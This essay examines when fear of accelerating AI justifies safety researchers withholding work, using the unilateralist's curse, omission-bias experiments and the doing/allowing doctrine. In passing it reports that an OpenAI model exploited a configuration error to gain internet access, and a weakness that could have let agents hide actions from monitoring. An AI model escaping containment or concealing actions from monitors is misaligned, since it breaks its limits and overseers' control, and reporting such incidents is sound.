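# Fear of doing harm in the AI safety community: when caution prevents useful work, and when it is justified

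## What the dispute is about

People who work to make artificial intelligence safe often worry that their own work will make it more dangerous. A paper on how to control a model may show other developers how to build a stronger one, and a campaign for regulation may turn half a legislature against the subject. Some researchers, funders and policy specialists respond by dropping projects, keeping results private or saying less in public than they believe. Critics think this restraint has prevented a great deal of useful work and provided very little protection. Defenders reply that safety-minded people have already done real damage by acting, and that more of them should have held back.

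### Capabilities and safety research

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, such as writing software or planning an experiment, and capabilities research enables the systems to do more. Safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent catastrophe. It includes alignment research, the study of how to give a system the goals its makers intend. An engineer who halves the cost of training a model is clearly doing capabilities research, and one who builds a test for whether a model deceives its users is clearly doing safety research.

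A lot of work advances both safety and capabilities. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer, and customers will also pay more for it. Truthfulness also involves both, because it requires accurate beliefs, confidence that matches their accuracy, and honest reporting of what the model has internally computed. Accuracy is a capability, so a team that trains for truthfulness may mostly improve accuracy.

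Measurement helps only up to a point, because some safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) closely track general capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) explains that capabilities rise with the amount of computation developers use, so scores on such a benchmark will go up as models grow even if nobody does safety research. It advises researchers to claim a safety gain only for differential progress, meaning safety improvements beyond what general progress would have delivered anyway. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, gives much the same advice.

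Following it takes foresight, which is scarce in theoretical work. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, offers two analogies for a successful theory of alignment. The theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound so that the user knows how large the error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Or it might resemble probability theory, which cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but which the people who discovered modern machine learning relied on heavily. MIRI's researchers thought it very hard to predict which further ideas a given insight would lead to.

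### Timelines, side effects and sign

Timelines are estimates of how long it will take AI to match or exceed people at most work, and to shorten timelines is to make that happen sooner. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, for example, treats the recent pace of progress as a sign that the median timeline is three years.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the best models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

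People infer different timelines from such results. METR also spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It concluded that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this moved many people towards shorter timelines. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google which, on his reading, show AI handling much shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmarks imply.

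A capabilities externality is AI progress that safety work causes as a side effect. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop this method, and it also made chatbots more useful as products.

How much such a side effect matters depends on how progress compounds. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from early 2023, describes a worrying case in which a small step today lifts everything that later researchers build on it, and dangerous AI arrives much sooner. A commenter objected that the essay's own model doesn't have this result. If capability C grows exponentially, so that dC/dt = kC, a one-off gain brings later progress forward by the time others would have needed to make the same gain, and that amount of time never grows. Suppose capability doubles every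 four months. A project that raised it by 1 percent overnight would then bring every later milestone forward by less than two days, and few safety papers do anything close to that. The worry still applies if a gain also raises the growth rate, for instance by drawing in investors. Whether a particular piece of safety work does this is a factual question that the formula can't answer.

An action does net harm, or is net negative, when its bad effects outweigh its good ones. For example, publishing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour would be net negative if it prevented one accident but helped cause two of the same size. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action does more good than harm. A strict licensing law, for instance, might stop a reckless developer, or it might let a more reckless one abroad take the lead.

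### Who is arguing

The AI safety community is small compared with the AI industry, and the two overlap. Many safety researchers work at the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People worried about AI risk helped found all three. Other researchers work at nonprofits such as MIRI, which has focused on theory, and METR and Redwood Research, which inspect what the companies do. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

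A few large funders pay for much of the nonprofit work on AI safety, so one funder's worry about a project can decide whether it happens. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

No professional body sets rules on these questions. People debate the norms in posts and comment threads, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Nate Soares of MIRI, for example, posted a request for people to stop advancing AI capabilities. Nobody has to follow such a request, but a graduate student can feel strong pressure to comply when friends and future employers all read the same site.

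The main dates are these:

- November 2018: MIRI announces that it will keep most of its research private by default.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and commercial competition in AI intensifies.
- Early 2023: *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* sets out the case for a much higher bar before safety researchers advance capabilities.
- Later in 2023: *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* attacks the habit of abstaining.
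- July 2024: *Safetywashing* appears, with its evidence that some safety benchmarks mostly track capabilities.
- September 2026: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after one of them exploits a configuration error to gain limited internet access; training resumes on 1 October.

### Three ways of slowing AI

Nearly everyone in the dispute thinks slower AI progress could be good in some circumstances. They disagree about who should slow it down, and *I Would Have Solved Alignment* sorts the options by whom they restrict.

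Governments can slow AI by law, through regulation in one country or an international ban on models above a certain size. A law binds developers whether or not they care about the risk. Developers can also agree among themselves to stop for a time, which binds only those worried enough to sign. The remaining option is individual withdrawal, in which a person abstains from AI work, publication or investment to avoid speeding up AI, which binds no one else.

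OpenAI's pause in September 2026 does not fit any of these well. It looks like withdrawal by a whole company because it did not require competitors to stop, but OpenAI stopped to repair its containment and then resumed.

The dispute is mostly about whether individuals should stay out of AI research. Someone can favour a treaty that halts all large training runs and still think it a mistake for a worried student to avoid a doctorate in machine learning. Some critics of staying out argue that it makes legal limits on AI less likely, because officials listen to leading AI researchers, and fewer of them will take the risk seriously if everyone worried about it has avoided the field. One commenter under the essay argued the opposite, saying that researchers are more credible when they don't depend on an AI company for their pay.

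### What each side claims

The critics can grant that safety work sometimes speeds up AI, as long as this effect is usually tiny compared with the benefit. They have reason to expect that it is, because far more people work on capabilities than on safety. One more contribution to capabilities therefore changes little, while abandoning a safety project leaves a real gap.

The critics therefore make three complaints. The first is that founders and funders drop ambitious projects because someone can describe how they might backfire, which is possible for almost any ambitious project. The second is that researchers withhold results that other safety researchers could have built on and engineers at AI companies would need to read before applying. The third is that people who understand the risks avoid policymakers or soften what they say to them for fear of a backlash, so policymakers hear mainly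 from people with fewer scruples or more to sell.

The complaint about publication has spread well beyond the forums. METR let Anthropic remove confidential material from its November report, and the company took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it might speed up other developers. Infobae notes that METR admitted the public must therefore trust METR's judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and also had commercial reasons to guard its methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the removal was due to caution.

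Defenders of restraint accept that safety researchers will keep working, but they want much stronger evidence than a plausible case before anyone concerned about AI risk does something that speeds AI up. They argue that money, prestige and publications all reward capabilities work, so researchers who conclude that such work also helps safety should distrust that conclusion because it serves their own interests. One group can also go ahead without anyone else's consent, and nobody can take back a method once it is public. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* compares speeding up AI to theft. Stealing may be right in an emergency, but people rightly want overwhelming reasons before they accept that a particular case is such an emergency.

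The essay's claim about incentives is its weak point. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind did not recognise the description. The same comment thread includes a list of opposing pressures, including discomfort at contributing to a catastrophe and the higher status that peers give to safety work than to capabilities work. Both accounts probably describe some people. An engineer at a fast-growing company and a theorist whose whole social circle reads LessWrong face different temptations, and advice that corrects one temptation will make the other worse.

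### When caution is excessive

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who replied to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, thought that everyone agrees on weighing downsides against benefits, and that this has to be done case by case. If so, both sides can use the same test, under which caution is excessive if it prevents more good than harm, judged by what was known at the time.

In a hypothetical case, a team believes that its paper has an even chance of saving the safety field two weeks of work, and a 5 percent chance of making dangerous AI arrive a month sooner. If a week of safety progress is worth about as much as a week of extra time to prepare, publishing gains seven days on average and loses about a day and a half, so withholding the paper would be too cautious. If the 5 percent chance is instead that dangerous AI arrives a year sooner, the average loss rises to about eighteen days, and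 withholding the paper is justified. Reasonable people could disagree about which figure is right, and in practice much of the argument is over estimates like this one, which hardly anybody writes down.

The harm and the benefit of a team's work both depend on what would have happened if the team had not acted. If a rival group was about to publish the same method, most of the harm would have happened anyway, and so would most of the benefit. Critics of caution tend to discount the harm for this reason, while defenders of caution tend to discount the benefit.

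The words "on what was known at the time" mean that a project shouldn't be judged in hindsight, since luck can make a reckless project end well or a good bet end badly. Known cases also tend to understate what was lost through caution. When a safety project speeds up AI, it leaves products, papers and dates as evidence, but a project that someone abandoned out of fear usually leaves none.

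## The case for restraint when many people judge alone

Often several people could carry out the same project, and each judges separately whether its benefit outweighs its harm. Even if they are all careful and all want the same thing, harmful projects will go ahead too often, because it takes only one person to act, and that person will be whoever overrates the project most. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, and compare it to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

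One of their cases is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat is harder to judge. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told his colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this led to the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat. A more recent possible case comes from biology, where one team synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published the genome. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was an example of the unilateralist's curse.

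### The model

Suppose N people can each carry out a project whose true value is V, whoever does it. V is negative if the project does net harm. Nobody knows V, so each person forms an estimate equal to V plus an independent random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x.

When V is negative, a person wrongly goes ahead if their error is larger than −V, which has probability 1 − F(−V). All N people hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the probability that at least one acts is 1 − F(−V)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

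No one in the model is selfish or leans towards optimism. If their errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then a project with V = −1 does harm about as large as a typical error. One person judging alone would go ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 29 percent with two people, almost exactly 50 percent with four, 58 percent with five, and 82 percent with ten.

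The result depends heavily on how bad the project is compared with the errors. With five people, the chance that someone goes ahead is 84 percent if V is −0.5, 11 percent if V is −2, and less than 1 percent if V is −3. So the curse mostly affects projects whose harm is not much larger than the typical error, though that harm can still be large in absolute terms. If informed people disagree about whether a piece of AI research will save the world or end it, their errors are enormous, and a catastrophic project could still have a V of −1.

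A person who knows about the problem can correct for it by acting only when their estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold, assuming that the true values of projects also follow a standard normal distribution. The threshold is zero when only one person is able to act, 0.54 when two are, and 1 when four are.

The two-person case shows why the threshold rises with the number of people. Suppose Ana's estimate is exactly at the threshold, 0.54. The average project is worth nothing, and her evidence is only as reliable as that background fact, so she should expect a value halfway between zero and her estimate, 0.27, which still favours going ahead. But her choice changes the outcome only if Ben has decided against the project, since otherwise it happens anyway. Ben uses the same threshold, so if he decided against it, his estimate was below 0.54 and may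 have been far below it. Allowing for this lowers the value Ana should expect to zero. If three other people had held back instead of one, the evidence against the project would be stronger, and she would need a higher estimate to outweigh it.

In the model, this extra caution has little downside. With four people and a project worth −1, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that someone acts from 50 percent to 9 percent. For a project worth +1, the chance that someone acts falls from almost 100 percent to 94 percent.

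### When any one person can block a project

Now suppose that five people must all approve a project worth +1. Each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, so the chance that at least one blocks it is 58 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiler case formally equivalent to the original problem with the sign reversed, and they treat it as part of the same curse. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

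The correction reverses too. If four people each hold a veto, each should use it only when their estimate is below −1. They should let through projects they think are slightly harmful, because a veto matters only when the other three have approved.

Most real arrangements lie somewhere in between. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might have morally significant experiences, describes unilateral action and unanimous consent as two ends of a spectrum. With five people and the same errors as before, the model gives these results:

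| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 58% |

A researcher who can post a finished paper without asking anyone is in the top row, where the model implies that they should be more cautious than they would otherwise be. A founder who needs approval from each of five people is in the bottom row, where the model implies that the five should be bolder. People can also move between rows without noticing. If the researcher asks five friends about the paper and drops it when any one of them is worried, they have given each friend a veto. This rule protects well against a harmful paper, but it would also stop most papers worth +1.

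People in the AI safety community seem to use the argument mainly against acting. The EA Forum's reference entry, *Unilateralist's curse*, defines the curse in terms of outcomes with negative net value, which leaves out the spoiler case. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* reported that people brought it up especially when they wanted to stop someone else from doing something. Davis (2020) applied the missing case to online discussion in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, arguing that a person who gets a post suppressed as dangerous is also acting alone on a fallible judgment, and that with enough readers somebody will overestimate the danger of almost anything.

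Groups that want to keep a veto can reduce its drawbacks. In *The Superiority of Majority Rules with Veto Power*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) showed that a majority vote combined with a veto for each member does better than the usual unanimity rules. Under unanimity, a member with mild doubts must either hide them or block the proposal, but if the veto is separate from the vote, the member can vote no and still let the majority decide.

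### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone or block alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

People can pool their information and reasoning before anyone decides. The essay on digital minds gives an example with ten organisations that each judge a difficult question correctly 90 percent of the time. The chance that all ten get it right is about 35 percent. If criticism from inside and outside each organisation cut its error rate from 10 percent to 3 percent, that chance would rise to about 74 percent. But pooling takes time, and people may not know who else is in a position to act. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, so consulting widely causes the harm it was meant to prevent. People may also disagree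 even after hearing the same facts.

A person who can't consult anyone can still correct their own estimate, as Ana did. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people will do this. The correction requires a rough idea of how many others could act and how large everyone's errors are, and people seldom have a single number for the value of a real project.

The remaining remedy is to defer to a group about what to do while keeping one's own beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of five people may decide, the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead drops from 58 percent to 16 percent, since only one person's error now counts. A majority vote lowers it to 3 percent. As a group grows, its middle estimate tends to get more accurate and its highest estimate less accurate.

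In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when no vote is possible, a person should imagine one and go ahead only if they think most of the people able to act would approve.

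Who gets a vote, real or imagined, matters a great deal. Some people can't carry out a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never learned how. A vote among those who can will therefore lean towards enthusiasts. In AI, a poll of teams able to train the largest models would leave out everyone who had avoided that work on principle. A poll of AI safety researchers alone might lean towards caution.

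### Has acting alone mostly turned out badly?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought leaking was wrong. If he had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

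Their replies are reasonable but hard to test. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. A vote that included the public might have backed Ellsberg. And past societies may have discouraged independence so strongly that the curse happened to bring them closer to the right amount. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this has changed in science, which now rewards originality with prizes and honours, so less stands in the way of a harmful idea than before the Enlightenment.

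*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the historical concession much further. It says that loyalty, punishment, lost funding and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything, among other things, still hold people back from acting alone, and that a general rule of conformity would add to these restraints. Its examples of beneficial unilateralists include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov. It says that people who want to stop a project should argue from specific harms.

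Most of these examples don't bear on the model. It assumes that everyone involved wants the same thing, but Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Tubman, who led people out of slavery, defied people who did not share their goals. Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, is closer to a spoiler, since he prevented something. Semmelweis is the best case for the essay. He was right that doctors should disinfect their hands, and they wanted their patients to live as much as he did. But a hospital that tried his method and disliked the results could have stopped.

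Commenters under the essay argued about this. One said that the curse could be good until it suddenly wasn't, because some new technologies can do permanent damage on a global scale. Another wrote that if the inventor of the machine gun had abstained, someone else would have invented it slightly later, but an invention today might settle humanity's future for good. A third replied that every age has thought itself exceptional. Even if people have overestimated past dangers, though, the record is weak evidence about an irreversible mistake on a scale that nobody has yet experienced. The essay's demand for specific harms still stands, because the model helps estimate how much to discount a favourable estimate, not whether a particular project is harmful.

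In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics of the curse and asks where it matters. Existing institutions already catch many individual errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of development will test whether it is dangerous. An entrepreneur is probably wrong to expect success, but a market economy needs people to try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. He places future AI in all three groups, but expressly excludes the AI of 2016.

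Whether anything later in the process can catch the mistake is a more useful test than history. Many legislators can still amend or reject a proposed law, but a training method already posted online goes through no such stage. By Armstrong's reasoning, posting the method calls for much more hesitation than proposing the law, even when one person can do either.

### Do people correct for the curse?

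*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes a different objection, that the curse affects only people who reason badly. In its simpler model, a paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each of n researchers forms an impression of it that is correct with probability p. Suppose they all publish whenever their impression is favourable. One researcher's choice then matters only if everyone else has stayed silent, which means that everyone else had an unfavourable impression. In that case, for a researcher with a favourable impression, the chance that the paper is good is 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2)). With five researchers who are each right 75 percent of the time, this is about 4 percent, so a rational researcher would break the rule and not publish.

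But if everyone reasons like this, nobody publishes, regardless of their own impression, and silence no longer shows what the others think. Each researcher should then go back to trusting their own impression, which starts the cycle again. The cycle ends only if researchers with a favourable impression publish some of the time, at random. With fifteen researchers who are each right 75 percent of the time, each should publish about 15 percent of the papers they judge favourably.

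This helps less than the post's title implies. In that example, somebody still publishes a harmful paper about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone naively trusts their impression, and a good paper goes unpublished 18 percent of the time. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. According to the post itself, rational researchers acting alone do rather badly and should collaborate. The original paper already said that rational people would adjust their estimates. The post adds a clear demonstration of how much worse this works than talking to each other.

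It also matters whether real people make the adjustment. The post cites studies suggesting that firms bidding in federal auctions and individual jurors behave quite rationally. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) studied the unilateral case directly in *It Only Takes One*, with eight experiments involving 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones involving 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while in others members of the public played economic games. Everyone who could force an event to happen had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

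They found two opposing tendencies. People often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad result, so they sometimes held back when going ahead looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, the fear of sole responsibility reduced this excess.

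Baldava describes one of the games in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the experiment. A reward lies in either box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member privately receives a hint that points to one box and has a stated chance of being right, from 51 to 100 percent. Someone playing alone should insist on B whenever the hint points there. In a larger group, each member should require a more reliable hint before insisting on B. The best threshold for everyone to use is about 67 percent with two people, 74 percent with three, 82 percent with five and 96 percent with forty.

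Baldava approximates the experimental data with an average threshold of about 76 percent in groups of three and 77 percent in groups of forty, so the exact figures deserve little weight. If they are roughly right, participants did well in small groups but barely raised their threshold in large ones. Forty people who all used a threshold of 77 percent would open box B in almost nine out of ten of the rounds in which they should have left it shut. For a larger reward, Baldava raises the threshold by about four percentage points, which would make a group of three slightly too cautious.

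The experiments therefore support the warning in general but give less reason to apply it to a small field whose members think the stakes are very high. They also can't show how people behave after years of reading about the curse, as many AI safety researchers have.

### A community that reads the same forums

Some of the model's assumptions fit the AI safety community better than others. The errors are clearly not independent, because people who read the same posts and trust the same few writers tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from a source that all five share, the chance that somebody carries out a project worth −1 falls from 58 percent to 41 percent. Shared error therefore weakens the curse, but it also weakens the remedies. A majority of the five would wrongly approve the project about 11 percent of the time, up from 3 percent, because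 a vote can't remove an error that most of the voters share.

A commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a group in which nine in ten people take their opinion from a guru. Acting on the guru's view looks like respecting the majority, although it rests on one person's judgment. The remaining tenth might have reached the opposite view by many separate routes, in which case their agreement would be better evidence. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan about deference, but it adds a reason to think independently. A group has nothing to pool if its members have all copied the same opinion.

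The assumption of shared values fits the AI safety community better than most of the historical examples. Another commenter pointed out that people join effective altruism, where much of that community comes from, largely because they have similar ideas of the common good. But two people who both want to prevent catastrophe can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or whether to trust a particular company with a powerful system. If one of them goes ahead because of such a disagreement, they haven't necessarily made an error, and discounting their estimate won't settle it. Someone with a large financial stake in an AI company may not fit the assumption at all.

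The number of people who can act is also easy to miscount. One person can publish a paper or leak a method, but starting a major AI company takes investors and staff, each of whom can refuse, so it is much less unilateral than it looks. A safety project may need skills that only one team has. N is then 1, the threshold goes back to zero, and the curse is no reason for that team to hold back. Developers outside the community may release the same method anyway, which further complicates the count.

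Finally, the model assumes that people's errors average out to zero. If everyone in a group of four already underrates every project by one unit, they behave as if they had adopted a threshold of 1, which is the right amount of caution for four people. Telling them about the unilateralist's curse would then make them correct for it twice. Whether AI safety researchers underrate projects this way depends on how they weigh a possible harm against a benefit they might miss.

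## Why possible harm is weighed more heavily than missed benefit

Many AI safety researchers would blame a colleague for publishing a paper that speeds up AI, but few would blame one for leaving a useful paper unpublished. If the harm in the first case is as large as the lost benefit in the second, the two choices are equally bad when judged only by their consequences. Most people, and many moral philosophers, still consider causing the harm worse. Psychologists tend to describe this difference as a bias, while philosophers tend to describe it as a principle, and much of the dispute over restraint depends on which description is right.

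### The psychology

One critic of individual withdrawal gives three reasons why people weigh possible harm more heavily than missed benefit. Loss aversion makes people feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, so the fear of making AI more dangerous outweighs the hope of making it safer. Status quo bias favours leaving things as they are, and anyone who intervenes, especially by joining an AI company, seems to become responsible for the problem. Fear also distorts estimates of probability. A worried person doubts that AI researchers who take the risk seriously will lend the cause credibility, but readily believes that one capabilities paper will bring dangerous AI closer, although both predictions are equally vague.

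Psychologists have studied a closely related tendency in more detail. It is called omission bias, and it means judging harm that someone causes by acting as worse than equal harm that they fail to prevent. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that always prevents it but kills some children through side effects. The students stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 saves lives overall, yet 23 percent of the students would accept no deaths from the vaccine, 57 percent named a figure between 1 and 8, and only 9 percent accepted 9 or more.

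Ritov and Baron then changed one detail, so that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. In this version, 47 percent of the students accepted a death rate of 9. Both versions saved the same number of lives, so the death of a child who would otherwise have lived was what bothered many students. A few also objected that the government had no right to compel anyone.

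Another of their experiments is relevant to vague harms. Students deciding about their own child accepted, on average, about 5.5 deaths per 10,000 from the vaccine. The average fell to about 4.4 when they were told that 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects and that no available test could identify them. They were still choosing an overall death rate, and the new information told them nothing they could use about their own child. The average fell to 3.2 when the description attributed the danger to a chemical in the child's body. In a follow-up with 30 students, 18 were less willing to vaccinate when an unidentifiable group was at risk from the vaccine, and 3 were more willing. An unidentifiable group at risk from the disease had no consistent effect.

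Uncertainty about the effects of acting therefore made people less willing to act, while uncertainty about the effects of doing nothing had little effect on their choice. Someone deciding whether to release a safety tool can always find something they don't know about how others might misuse it. They know just as little about what will happen if nobody releases it, but this evidence suggests that this second uncertainty will trouble them less.

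This supports only part of the critic's account. Ritov and Baron looked for signs that the students were assuming the worst about their own child, and found none. The students held back but apparently didn't think the harm was more likely, so fear may change how much weight people give a possible harm rather than how probable it seems. Status quo bias also seems to be the wrong label. When Ritov and Baron separated it from omission bias in other experiments, the effect came from the distinction between acting and not acting. Loss aversion seemed to play a small part, because people who treat inaction as their starting point see a harm they failed to prevent as a missed gain. Several students in a pilot study wrote instead about responsibility, and one wrote that they would feel "more responsible for his death" if they had vaccinated the child.

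Later work suggests a real but moderate bias. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a related experiment that was successfully replicated in 2020 with 313 participants. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was weaker when people made decisions than when they assigned blame, and there were some signs of publication bias.

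People who decide on behalf of others may also be less prone to omission bias. In a study described in Scientific American, 2,400 people imagined a flu outbreak with a 10 percent chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5 percent chance of doing so. Those playing a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those choosing for themselves. Many AI safety researchers think of themselves as acting for the public, so they may be closer to the medical director than to the patient. That makes omission bias a weaker explanation of their caution than the student experiments alone would imply.

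### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people would not call it a bias to weigh possible harm more heavily than missed benefit. "First, do no harm" is an old rule in medicine, and some people in AI safety feel bound by a similar rule. They may also think it hypocritical to build powerful AI while campaigning against it.

Philosophers call the underlying idea the doctrine of doing and allowing. It holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. In *Summary*, a digest of a philosophy paper, Southan gives the example that knocking someone into a lake, where they drown, is worse than letting someone drown who is in the lake for some other reason.

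Ritov and Baron accept that the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is usually sound, because people who cause harm more often intend it, and people who fail to prevent it often don't know about it. They think the distinction no longer holds when someone must choose and knows the outcome of each option. If five randomly chosen people will die if you act and ten if you don't, acting makes everyone safer, and everyone would want you to act.

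*The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019), the paper that Southan summarises, describes a case that counts against this reasoning. A town can buy an ambulance with a computer that prevents the driver from stopping whenever running over a pedestrian is the only way to save a larger number of patients inside. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so everyone is safer with this ambulance. MacAskill and Mogensen expect most people to say that the town still must not use it. Ritov and Baron hold that such intuitions are what is in dispute, so citing them can't settle the question. But people who hold the doctrine after thinking it through haven't miscalculated, and an experiment on students can't refute them.

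### How a rule against harm could forbid almost everything

MacAskill and Mogensen raise a different problem for the doctrine. They argue that, if its supporters take long-term effects seriously, it requires people to do as little as possible. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary actions have enormous indirect effects. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who will cause some fatal accidents, prevent others and alter further conceptions.
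2. Nobody can foresee these effects, so there is no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing harm. They are also stronger than the reasons for giving someone else an equal benefit, which is why most people think it wrong to drive over one person in order to reach and save five.
4. No matching bonus exists for producing a benefit personally. If you could use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or leave it for someone who will save five, you should leave it.
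5. The indirect effects of an action are far larger than the direct ones, so they decide whether it is permissible.
6. Sitting still counts as allowing things to happen.

Suppose, for example, that a trip to buy milk will eventually cause 500 deaths and prevent 500, and that harm a person does counts twice as much as harm they allow. The trip scores 500 − 1,000 = −500, and the milk is too minor to change that. A person who stays home faces an equally unpredictable future but only allows what happens in it, so if 500 people die and 500 survive who might not have, the score is zero. By this scoring, the shopper should stay home and avoid nearly every other activity too.

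MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd. They offer it as a reason to think that part of ordinary morality is wrong, and they consider several ways to avoid it.

The philosopher James Lenman argued that effects nobody could foresee don't affect whether an action is right. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this view needs a probability threshold below which effects don't count, and that no fixed threshold works. Suppose pressing a button has a chance of killing one person that is just low enough to ignore. If you learned that it had the same chance of killing a million people, you would have to reconsider pressing it.

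A reply more relevant to AI is that most indirect harm passes through other people's free choices. A researcher who publishes a training method doesn't build the dangerous system that a company later makes with it. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. Selling seems wrong even though the dictator would otherwise buy them from a competitor. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* objects that people may blame the trader, but they don't blame every supplier whose goods made a murder possible. That seems right, and it puts safety researchers somewhere in between. A researcher who hands a method to a company that is waiting for it looks like the trader, while one whose paper somebody combines with ten others years later looks more like a firm that sold the steel for a murder weapon.

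The trader example also weakens the argument that a rival would soon have published the method anyway. Under the doctrine, that doesn't excuse the person who publishes it.

Inaction can also count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate, you have killed them rather than merely let them die. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes this case special, so they aren't fully confident that their argument requires sitting still. If it doesn't, they think it demands something almost as bleak, such as a life without plans or intentions.

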